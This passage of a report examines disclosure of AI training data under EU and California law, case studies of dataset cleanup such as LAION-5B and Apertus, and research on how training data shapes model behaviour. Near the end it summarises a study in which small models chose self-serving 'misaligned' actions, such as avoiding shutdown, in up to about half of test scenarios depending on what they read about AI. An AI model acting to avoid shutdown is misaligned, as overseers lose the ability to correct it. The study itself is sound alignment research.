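- **Illegal content.** OpenAI wrote that its measures "may include" automated filtering, so a reader cannot tell what it actually did. The lab criticised Microsoft for similar wording, and found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI writes in its summary that it uses AI models to generate extra training examples in languages and subjects where specialised data are comparatively scarce. This suggests that OpenAI measures gaps in its data and fills some of them, though it does not specify which languages or how many examples. OpenAI presumably does this to improve its models and would do it without any law.

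It is often unclear which models a summary covers. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. OpenAI may not need separate summaries if these are variants of one model, but the lab could not establish whether they are. Google published single documents for whole families of models, even where the lab thought the models differed a lot in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 filing applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats the phrase. An outsider cannot tell where one lifecycle ends and the next begins.

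The summaries are also hard to find. The act requires companies to publish them alongside the model, but OpenAI linked its summary from a general help page about the AI Act. The lab had to search extensively by hand to find those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026, *Recommendations*) suggest that the AI Office host every summary on one website, as ClinicalTrials.gov does for trial results.

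### The summaries that do give detail

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus, a family of open language models, was the best of the first five, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as an example for others. The French company Pleias now has the highest grades, with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenLLM France has an A and an A+ for one of its models.

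SpeakLeash's summary for its Bielik model received lower grades, but it is more informative about composition than most. It uses an optional box to explain that the data concentrate on Polish and EU law and administration and include the Wikipedia editions in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. The summary lost marks because it refers readers to research papers for the list of public datasets.

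These projects show that a small team can fill in the template, but not that it would be easy for OpenAI to do the same. Open projects often publish their data anyway and want people to know what is in them, whereas a company that sells access to its models has more to hide and faces more legal risk.

Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with all four of the developers whose documents were clearly summaries, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to use them in its next summary, but that summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

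### The same data, described to two regulators

Several developers have described much the same data twice, once for the EU and once under California's AB 2013. The California documents are shorter and mostly vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's public systems. The law firm Goodwin compared it with Anthropic's summary in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company had identified a specific dataset.

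| | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, EU (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic, California | Anthropic, EU (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions" of tokens of all types | Over 10 trillion text tokens, plus ranges for images, audio and video | "Billions" of tokens | Over 10 trillion text tokens, plus a range for images |
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
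| Web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot | Mentioned, general-purpose | ClaudeBot |
| Copyrighted material | May be included | Template does not ask | May be included | Template does not ask |

Anthropic's two figures are hard to reconcile. The California document puts the amount of text in the billions, which means below one trillion, so the EU summary describes at least ten times as much. Anthropic wrote the California document months earlier, for models released since 2022, and newer models may have been trained on more text. But Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and thinks "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000.

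Anthropic's EU and California disclosures also differ on books. In the EU template's box for other sources, Anthropic said that some of its data came from "acquired physical texts", presumably books that it scanned. Johnston found nothing in the California document that clearly covered scanned books, although Anthropic had hired someone in 2024 to obtain books in bulk for scanning. Anthropic may have disclosed more in the EU because the template has a separate box for each type of source, or because the EU can impose heavy fines.

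California obtained some facts that the EU did not ask for. In its California disclosure, OpenAI stated that some of its data may be copyrighted or personal, and that it first used its datasets in 2021. Google's California statement, which Shen and colleagues quote, contains a similar admission in one brief text covering all its generative AI products, from Search to YouTube. Companies seem to give each regulator roughly what the form requests and little more. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the California disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contains enough information to change how anyone handles training data.

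Johnston also suspects that Anthropic had its own chatbot write the California document. An AI-text detector classified all of it as machine-written, and the file's title still contained the word "draft". The detector might be wrong, and a machine-written summary could still be accurate. But when Johnston asked the chatbot to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, it produced some phrases nearly identical to those in the document. Disclosure might change a dataset if someone filling in the form notices a gap, but that won't happen if the company can complete the form without anybody looking at the data.

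xAI, which is suing to block AB 2013, posted a California statement anyway, and Johnston thinks it is about as vague as OpenAI's. xAI's EU summary for Grok 4.5 has a C for both transparency and usefulness. That puts it slightly behind OpenAI on transparency and slightly ahead on usefulness, so open opposition to a disclosure law doesn't seem to predict a worse filing.

### Why developers publish so little

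According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the EU policy news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. The assessors have some sympathy, because they struggled to decide what an ideal answer in the template's open text boxes would look like, and the finished summaries varied widely in form. But the Commission had published the template in July 2025, and four small developers had completed it by January.

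Companies object most strongly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. xAI argues in its lawsuit that AB 2013 gives competitors a guide to how it builds its models, with no clear benefit to consumers. The choice and mix of data probably are valuable secrets, but the argument is weaker against the EU template, which does not cover the mix or the filtering methods. Warso and Keller doubt that a list of domains would reveal anything valuable, because they believe all the large developers collect more or less the whole public web. They suspect that companies would rather not make this obvious. Nobody can test their claim until companies publish their lists.

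Critics also warn that a list of crawled domains would help publishers decide whom to sue, and the New York Times is already suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer asked California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He argued that AI companies were increasingly cooperating with copyright holders, citing OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press.

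The sums make this motive plausible. Johnston puts Anthropic's settlement over its training data at $1.5 billion. The largest EU fine for an inadequate summary is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, which exceeds $1.5 billion only for a company with turnover above $50 billion. A smaller company might reasonably fear lawsuits more than the regulator. The comparison is loose, because a fuller summary would not always lead to a lawsuit and a company could face more than one fine.

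### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Two days later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law, including developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

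Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. If one does not, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine it for failing to reply, separately from any fine for a missing or poor summary. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary yet. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Those companies could be useful because they have a commercial reason to want better information about the data.

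After these requests, the lab's count of published summaries rose from 39 to 80. The requests may have caused some of the increase, but developers also released many new models in the same months and the lab kept searching for summaries. Later questions have concerned other parts of the act. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

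The first round focused on missing documents and copyright, which suits the summary's purpose but doesn't push anyone to change who or what is in a dataset. The FDA's notices about missing trial results didn't either.

### What developers disclose without a law

Voluntary documentation was patchy before the AI Act applied. The usual format is a model card, a short page that describes a model, its training and its uses. In 2024, Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 44.2 percent of models there had a card, and the cards varied greatly in structure and content. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. If the new cards caused the higher downloads, users reward documentation,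 at least when choosing between free models, but they would not necessarily reward better data.

Large companies that sell their models have become less open in some cases. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about the making and use of their main models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December 2025, the scores fall into three groups:

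| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* score about 41 on average. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. The index reports that, among the six companies in all three editions since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two places. Training data have been among the least transparent topics every year.

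The index's researchers conclude that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it cares about openness, because no outside pressure acts on all companies alike. The EU template may be starting to apply such pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI scored very differently in the index, yet all their EU summaries have a C or C+ for transparency. The two scales measure different things, so this is only a hint that a compulsory form leads companies to a similar and fairly low standard.

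Companies that disclose voluntarily do not always file the form. The lab's list of models without a summary includes four of IBM's and two of Writer's, while Mistral, near the bottom of the index, has filed at least five. IBM may well have published similar information elsewhere, since the index counts disclosures wherever they appear, but readers would have to find it and could not easily compare it with other companies'.

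## Has documentation led anyone to change a training dataset?

Developers have removed images, links and web pages from several well-known training datasets, but no documentation law seems to have prompted any of these removals. Most came after outsiders examined the data themselves or because website owners refused permission.

This is only weak evidence that the laws don't work. The duties are very new, and developers probably collected much of their data before the laws took effect. A company would also not have to mention that it had dropped an embarrassing source before filling in the form. Voluntary documentation and open datasets are older, so for now we can learn more from them.

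### Engineers with and without a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. Gebru and colleagues hoped the answers would help people choose suitable data and reduce bias in their models.

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether engineers who receive a datasheet notice more problems. She gave 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, a hypothetical assignment to build software that would detect faces on a jewellery chain's security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people.

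Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet stating that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, asking increasingly direct questions about problems with the data and finally whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

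| | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an ethical issue unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Proposed replacing the data | 4 | 0 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, but the numbers are small. If it had no effect and the same 11 people would have raised an issue unprompted either way, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time. The result for replacing the data looks stronger, since chance would put all four people in the datasheet group only about 4 percent of the time. But Boyd could have compared many other answers, which makes it more likely that one would differ by chance, and one engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

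All 12 engineers without a datasheet could name a problem by the end of the interview. The datasheet therefore probably taught engineers little and mainly brought the problem to mind while they were still planning. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethical issues might help a lot.

One engineer dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer began to feel uncomfortable. None of the twelve items in AB 2013 covers such an analysis. Another engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already raised some of the concerns, but still read it critically.

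Boyd's design could not show whether anyone would go on to change the data. The participants had no other dataset to switch to and no manager to persuade, so proposing a replacement was easy. They also disagreed about what a better dataset would look like. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some the US population, and others equal numbers from each group. One engineer planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people, which would have changed the skin-tone counts without adding any new people.

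Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with working teams on real projects, where most engineers would have less documentation to read. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets and found that it usually explained how to use the data, but covered how the data was generated and maintained very poorly. Timing is also a problem, because developers have already chosen how to collect the data by the time an engineer opens the datasheet. *TEDI* (2025), an audit of dataset documentation, argues that a dataset's ethical traits arise from those choices.

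### Looking inside LAION-5B and ImageNet

LAION-5B is an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions, which the non-profit group LAION published for AI research. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding 1,008 working links to child sexual abuse images in the index (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

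LAION withdrew the dataset at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete it. Eight months later it released a cleaned version (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION compared these, and others from Thiel, with fingerprints of the images in its dataset and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. A broader filter for suspected pornography and abuse removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1 percent of the dataset.

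A published summary would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. LAION had filtered for this kind of material before the first release and described its filters publicly in 2021. In the EU's format, it could truthfully have reported those filters, a size range and a link to Common Crawl, its source. The 2,236 bad links were about one in every 2.6 million. Thiel could find them only because LAION had published the links.

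The new version of the dataset did not change models already trained on the old one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed online until the week of the re-release.

ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, changed because of its labels for people. Its makers had taken the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of the 2,832 categories of people were slurs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 graduate students reviewed the list and marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, either because the words were offensive or because they might cause offence when applied to a photograph, as labels for sexual orientation can.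 The team planned to remove all of these categories, along with 600,040 images, about half of ImageNet's photographs of people.

The cause of this change is less clear than for LAION-5B. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the team announced the removal shortly after *ImageNet Roulette* went viral in 2019. This art project by Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford labelled people's photographs with ImageNet's categories. But the team says on the ImageNet website that its review had been running for a year, and that it had switched off downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. The art project may have hastened the announcement, but it probably didn't start the review. Both the artists and the reviewers worked from the categories and images themselves.

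The removal also matters less than its size suggests, because most researchers use a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The team did not rebalance the remaining photographs by sex, skin colour or age, but planned a tool that would let each user choose their own mix. Birhane, in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), judged that ImageNet remained troublesome despite its creators' efforts.

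Neither kind of inspection is possible for the data behind the best-known chatbots, because their developers do not publish the data or the names of the websites they copied.

### Why Apertus removed web pages

Apertus, the Swiss model whose EU summary earned top marks, is the clearest case of legal duties changing a training dataset, though the duty to publish a summary was not the one that mattered most.

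EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible web pages for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). Owners usually opt out in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers may copy.

Developers who honour robots.txt files generally check them only when they copy a page. A dataset built from old crawls therefore keeps pages whose owners have since objected to copying. CommonPool, a collection of images and captions, comes from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt. Yet *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found 353,000 robots.txt files on its source sites that named Common Crawl's crawler. The owners probably added the instruction after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

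Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how the Swiss team dealt with this:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to two large web collections, and took the top million English and the top million non-English sites.
2. In January 2025 they fetched each site's current robots.txt file.
3. If the file blocked any of 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or blocked all crawlers, they deleted everything from that site in every crawl back to 2013.
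4. If they could not find a file, they kept the site.

This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The non-English losses were mainly in widely used European languages. The check did not benefit owners of sites outside the top two million.

The opt-out rule explains this removal much better than the disclosure rule does. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they designed their filters to comply with the AI Act's provisions on data, and that they wanted to respect owners' consent. The team could have met the disclosure rule by leaving the pages in and describing what it had done. It would have had the same reason to delete them if the EU had only the opt-out rule.

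The two rules may still help each other. Under the EU template, providers explain how they respected opt-outs, so a company that ignored them would have to admit it, stay vague or lie. Apertus discloses much more than the template requires. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version still applies opt-outs to old crawls, and that the team publishes a list of every dataset it used, with the version and licence, so anyone can check whether a site that opted out is still in the data.

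Filters that the law doesn't require changed the composition of the data far more:

| Filter | Text it covered | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Website opt-outs | English | About 8% |
| Website opt-outs | Other languages | About 4% |
| Toxic content | Nine languages | 5% of documents in each |
| Quality | 20 widely used languages other than English | Two-thirds, and 90% late in training |

The team also chose to make about 40 percent of its training text non-English. The EU template does not require a description of the quality filtering, but the team published one.

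Other developers may fear that honouring opt-outs would make their models worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant drop in performance so far, but it tested only models small enough for a university to train.

### Naming companies whose products fail

Publishing a product's error rates seems to have changed training data more directly than describing the data has. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Yang and colleagues note that researchers partly attribute such gaps to a shortage of some skin tones in the training images. In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training data and was collecting more, with attention to skin tone, sex and age.

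Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for these women.

This suggests that public naming pushed the three companies to improve, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time and their progress is unknown. The three companies could also have tuned their software to the kind of photographs in the test, which were portraits of members of parliament. Still, unlike the training-data summaries, the audit gave each company a number, set it beside its rivals' numbers, and made clear which direction was better. Buolamwini and Gebru also needed no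 access to anyone's training data.

### Lawsuits and silence

Disclosure can also make developers disclose less next time. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that listed the sources of its training data and the share of each. The list included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Writers who sued Meta that July pointed to the list in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published less than two weeks later, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources.

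Meta must have written most of the second paper before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused the change, though the risk of being sued may have. Other motives are at least as plausible. OpenAI named the sources of GPT-3's training data in 2020 but gave no details of GPT-4's in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that developers who release a model without its data often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

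A company that fears a lawsuit can either stop using the risky material or stop disclosing it, which is cheaper. Not disclosing it also prevents the kind of inspection that led LAION to clean its dataset.

### Websites that withdraw their pages

Meanwhile, website owners are changing the composition of web data without any developer deciding to improve it. Longpre and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), found that in less than a year, robots.txt files came to restrict about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and in similar collections. Terms of service restricted nearly 45 percent in some way. A developer who honoured those terms as well as robots.txt would lose far more text than Apertus did. Longpre and colleagues expect the remaining data to be older, with less from news sites and forums.

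The sites that opt out are not a random sample. Lawenda cites research by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Suppose a crawl covers 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites of equal size, and a developer drops every site that blocks a crawler:

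| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable sites | 900 | 360 |
| Misinformation sites | 100 | 91 |
| Misinformation share | 10% | 20% |

The developer has done what the owners asked, and the share of misinformation has doubled. A quality filter might remove much of that misinformation, but applying one would be a separate decision.

A newer survey by Lawenda, covering 3.4 million websites in October 2026, found that the share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others, so the share of text that owners have withdrawn is probably much larger than the share of sites.

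Many site owners did not choose to opt out. Around August 2026, Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, added a line to its customers' sites refusing AI training, and owners who want to allow training must change the setting. That default produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84 percent, close to Germany's. When owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1 percent of a provider's sites have one.

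Researchers who study the web through Common Crawl will miss part of this change because its crawler skips sites that block it. Lawenda drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains and found that 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of the sites on a list derived from Common Crawl. A developer who used such a list would underestimate the opt-out rate by about a third.

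Disclosure could speed up these withdrawals. If providers named the websites they had crawled, as the EU template asks, more owners would learn that a model had been trained on their pages, and some would block the crawlers. Disclosure would then change the next dataset, but by removing the sites with the most attentive owners.

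## If the data changed, would the model behave differently?

Changing a model's training data can change its behaviour a great deal, but evening out the numbers of men and women, or of racial groups, often does little. The evidence is much better for classifiers than for language models. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and researchers can retrain one dozens of times on different mixes of patients. Training even a small language model from scratch is expensive, so experiments usually compare only a few versions.

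### How a group's error depends on its numbers

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error that a classifier makes on one group, g:

error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. Only the group's own examples can reduce the first term of the error, while examples from any group can reduce the second. The constants σ and τ set the size of these two terms, and p and q set how fast each shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

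They estimated the constants for five datasets. In the simplest, a classifier looked at photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes and judged whether each subject travels by air or by land. The two groups were animals and vehicles. For animals, σ was 1.9, p was 0.47, δ was 0.0011 and τ was practically zero, so pictures of vehicles hardly helped with animals. With 1,000 animal pictures, the predicted error is:

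1.9² × 1,000^(−0.47) + 0.0011 ≈ 0.142, or 14.2%

| Animal pictures in the training data | Predicted error on animals | Reduction from the next 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.6% | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 10.2% | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 0.1 points |

Adding 500 pictures helps a group that already has 500 about 50 times as much as one that has 10,000. The formula does not cover groups smaller than 500 here. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the exact constants, because a range of values fits the data, but the curve flattens in all five datasets.

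Training examples from one group help a model with other groups to varying degrees. For classifiers that predict a reader's rating from a book review, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number in the same genre. For classifiers of skin lesions, images from older patients helped with younger patients, but the reverse was hardly true.

The formula also implies that, if the constants are the same for every group, the mix of data that minimizes average error across users gives a small group more than its share of the population. With p = 0.47, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should supply about 18 percent of the examples. In a clinical trial, that would be a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 1.8, far above the range that counts as adequate.

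### When balance matters

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, an early study of this question in medical images, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25 points, kept the number of images of each disease equal for both sexes, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

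Classifiers trained on one sex did worse on the other. Those trained on datasets with 25 percent of images from the minority sex still performed significantly worse on that sex than classifiers trained on equal numbers of each. However, a balanced dataset with half as many women worked about as well for women as one containing only women, which is consistent with diminishing returns from adding more women.

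Later work suggests that the result does not hold everywhere. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports large gaps between the sexes only when classifiers were tested on the NIH chest X-rays, regardless of which of two datasets they were trained on. Larrazabal and colleagues used the NIH collection for their main results, though they confirmed the pattern on a second one. Cropping the images to remove breast tissue did not close the gap, so breast tissue is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may be something about the NIH patients or their labels.

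Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer the best explanation so far of when balance helps. They took classifiers that had already learned a task and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in 11 steps. For chest X-rays, a classifier trained further on no older patients did as well on them as one trained further only on older patients. For skin images, accuracy on pictures from one source fell by almost 10 percent when the further training included none of them.

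The difference seems to lie in how the model represents its inputs. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. The model represents red and green digits almost identically, so it can learn from red digits alone and still classify green ones. But it represents digits below five quite differently from those above, and if it trains on only one of these groups, it does badly on the other.

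They also prove a limit for the simple case where only the model's last layer changes. Let ε measure how differently the model represents two groups with the same diagnosis, from 0 (identical) to 1. Changing the mix of the groups can then change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02, 2ε is 4 percentage points. For the low and high digits, ε was 0.17, which would allow 34 points, so the limit is informative only when the model represents the groups almost identically.

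Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the data by sex or race had little effect on two large radiology models, while balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A developer who balanced only the categories that lawmakers name could miss the ones that most affect the model's accuracy. But Alloula and colleagues worry that companies could use their findings to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups. Their study also used coarse categories, such as white and non-white.

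### Gaps with other causes

Balancing the training data narrows some performance gaps between groups but not others, even with the same images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built datasets of skin lesions with seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages. The gap between the sexes came mainly from imbalance. It was large when most patients were men and vanished in the standard model when the numbers were equal. But the models always performed best on patients aged 50 or under, even when those patients supplied only 5 percent of the images. The researchers repeated each experiment only five times and ran no significance tests, though the age pattern held throughout.

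*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) reports that models trained to outline breast tumours on MRI scans did worse on younger women. The models were scored on how closely their outlines overlapped with those drawn by expert radiologists, with 1 being a perfect match. With 349 patients from each of three age groups, the average score was 0.730 for women aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group. Giving every age group the same number of easy and hard scans left the gap almost unchanged. Younger women's tumours were more varied and on average 66 percent larger, so their scans may just be harder to learn from.

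Labels can also cause gaps. When Parikh and colleagues trained the model on outlines drawn by another program instead of by radiologists, the gap grew by 66 percent, although the patients were the same. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a related experiment that simulated missed diagnoses by relabelling a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. This did no significant harm when a model could hardly tell the groups apart, because it learned the right answer from the other group, but performance on the mislabelled group fell when the groups were easy to tell apart.

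Another cause is a shortcut, a feature that tends to appear with the right answer in the training data. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more likely to judge patients without a drain free of the condition. Patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain are often untreated, and they need the diagnosis most. A perfect count of patients by age, sex and race would not show how many had drains.

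The most common cause of racial gaps in chest X-ray models may be that some groups' scores run higher than others'. A classifier scores each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a cut-off, which is normally the same for everyone. More healthy people in a higher-scoring group therefore get false alarms, even if the model ranks the sick above the healthy equally well in every group.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. Ranking did not differ significantly by race in any model at either hospital, but false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised a false alarm on 28 of 100 clear X-rays from White patients and 13 of 100 from Hispanic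 patients. It also caught 70 of 100 real findings in White patients and 50 of 100 in Hispanic patients, so Hispanic patients had fewer false alarms but more missed disease.

Balancing the data did not narrow the gap in false alarms between groups. The researchers trained new versions of the part of the model that reads the image, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. The gap between the groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 9.6 per 100 clear X-rays with balanced data, 9.2 with publicly available versions and 9.3 with an untrained version that had random settings. This does not fully test a balanced dataset, because the final classifier still learned from the ordinary mix of patients. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the cut-off for each group before retraining, but they did not test whether separate cut-offs would work.

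Observational studies make it easy to mistake these causes for the effect of the mix. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI performed worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were rarer in the data. But without changing the mix, nobody can tell whether it performed worse because there were fewer of these patients or because their X-rays were harder to read. It performed better on men than on women in all three datasets tested, including two with fairly even numbers of each.

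### What a language model reads

Most experiments on language models' training data add or remove a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models on about 550 billion tokens each, after filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and no better than guessing on one test of hazardous biology.

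The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. But the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model that can search the web might make up for the missing knowledge.

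Small additions can have large effects too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models that differed only in what they read about AI. They then gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own ends, for example by avoiding shutdown. This table gives the share of answers in which the model chose that "misaligned" action:

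| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the extra documents on the questions from articles, so a model might have done better on those questions by repeating specific examples. But the benefit was just as clear on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and they only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

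The mix of training data may matter less for general ability as training runs grow. Developers usually filter web text for quality, but filtering also discards data that a large model could learn from. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, estimate that for one collection of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, not filtering may become the best choice when training uses around 10³⁰ computing operations.

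None of these experiments changed the balance of languages or cultures, which the EU's summary is supposed to help people judge. Alloula and colleagues leave the balance of languages in large language models to future research. The formula from Rolf and colleagues gives some reason to expect that the first texts in a rare language would help a model far more than later ones, and that text in related languages might also help. The formula is less useful for cultural bias because it predicts errors, and people from different cultures may disagree about which answers are errors.

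### Later training can hide an effect or bring it out

After pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most text, developers usually train a chatbot on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then on comparisons of better and worse answers (preference training). In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the example conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the text the models had already been trained on.

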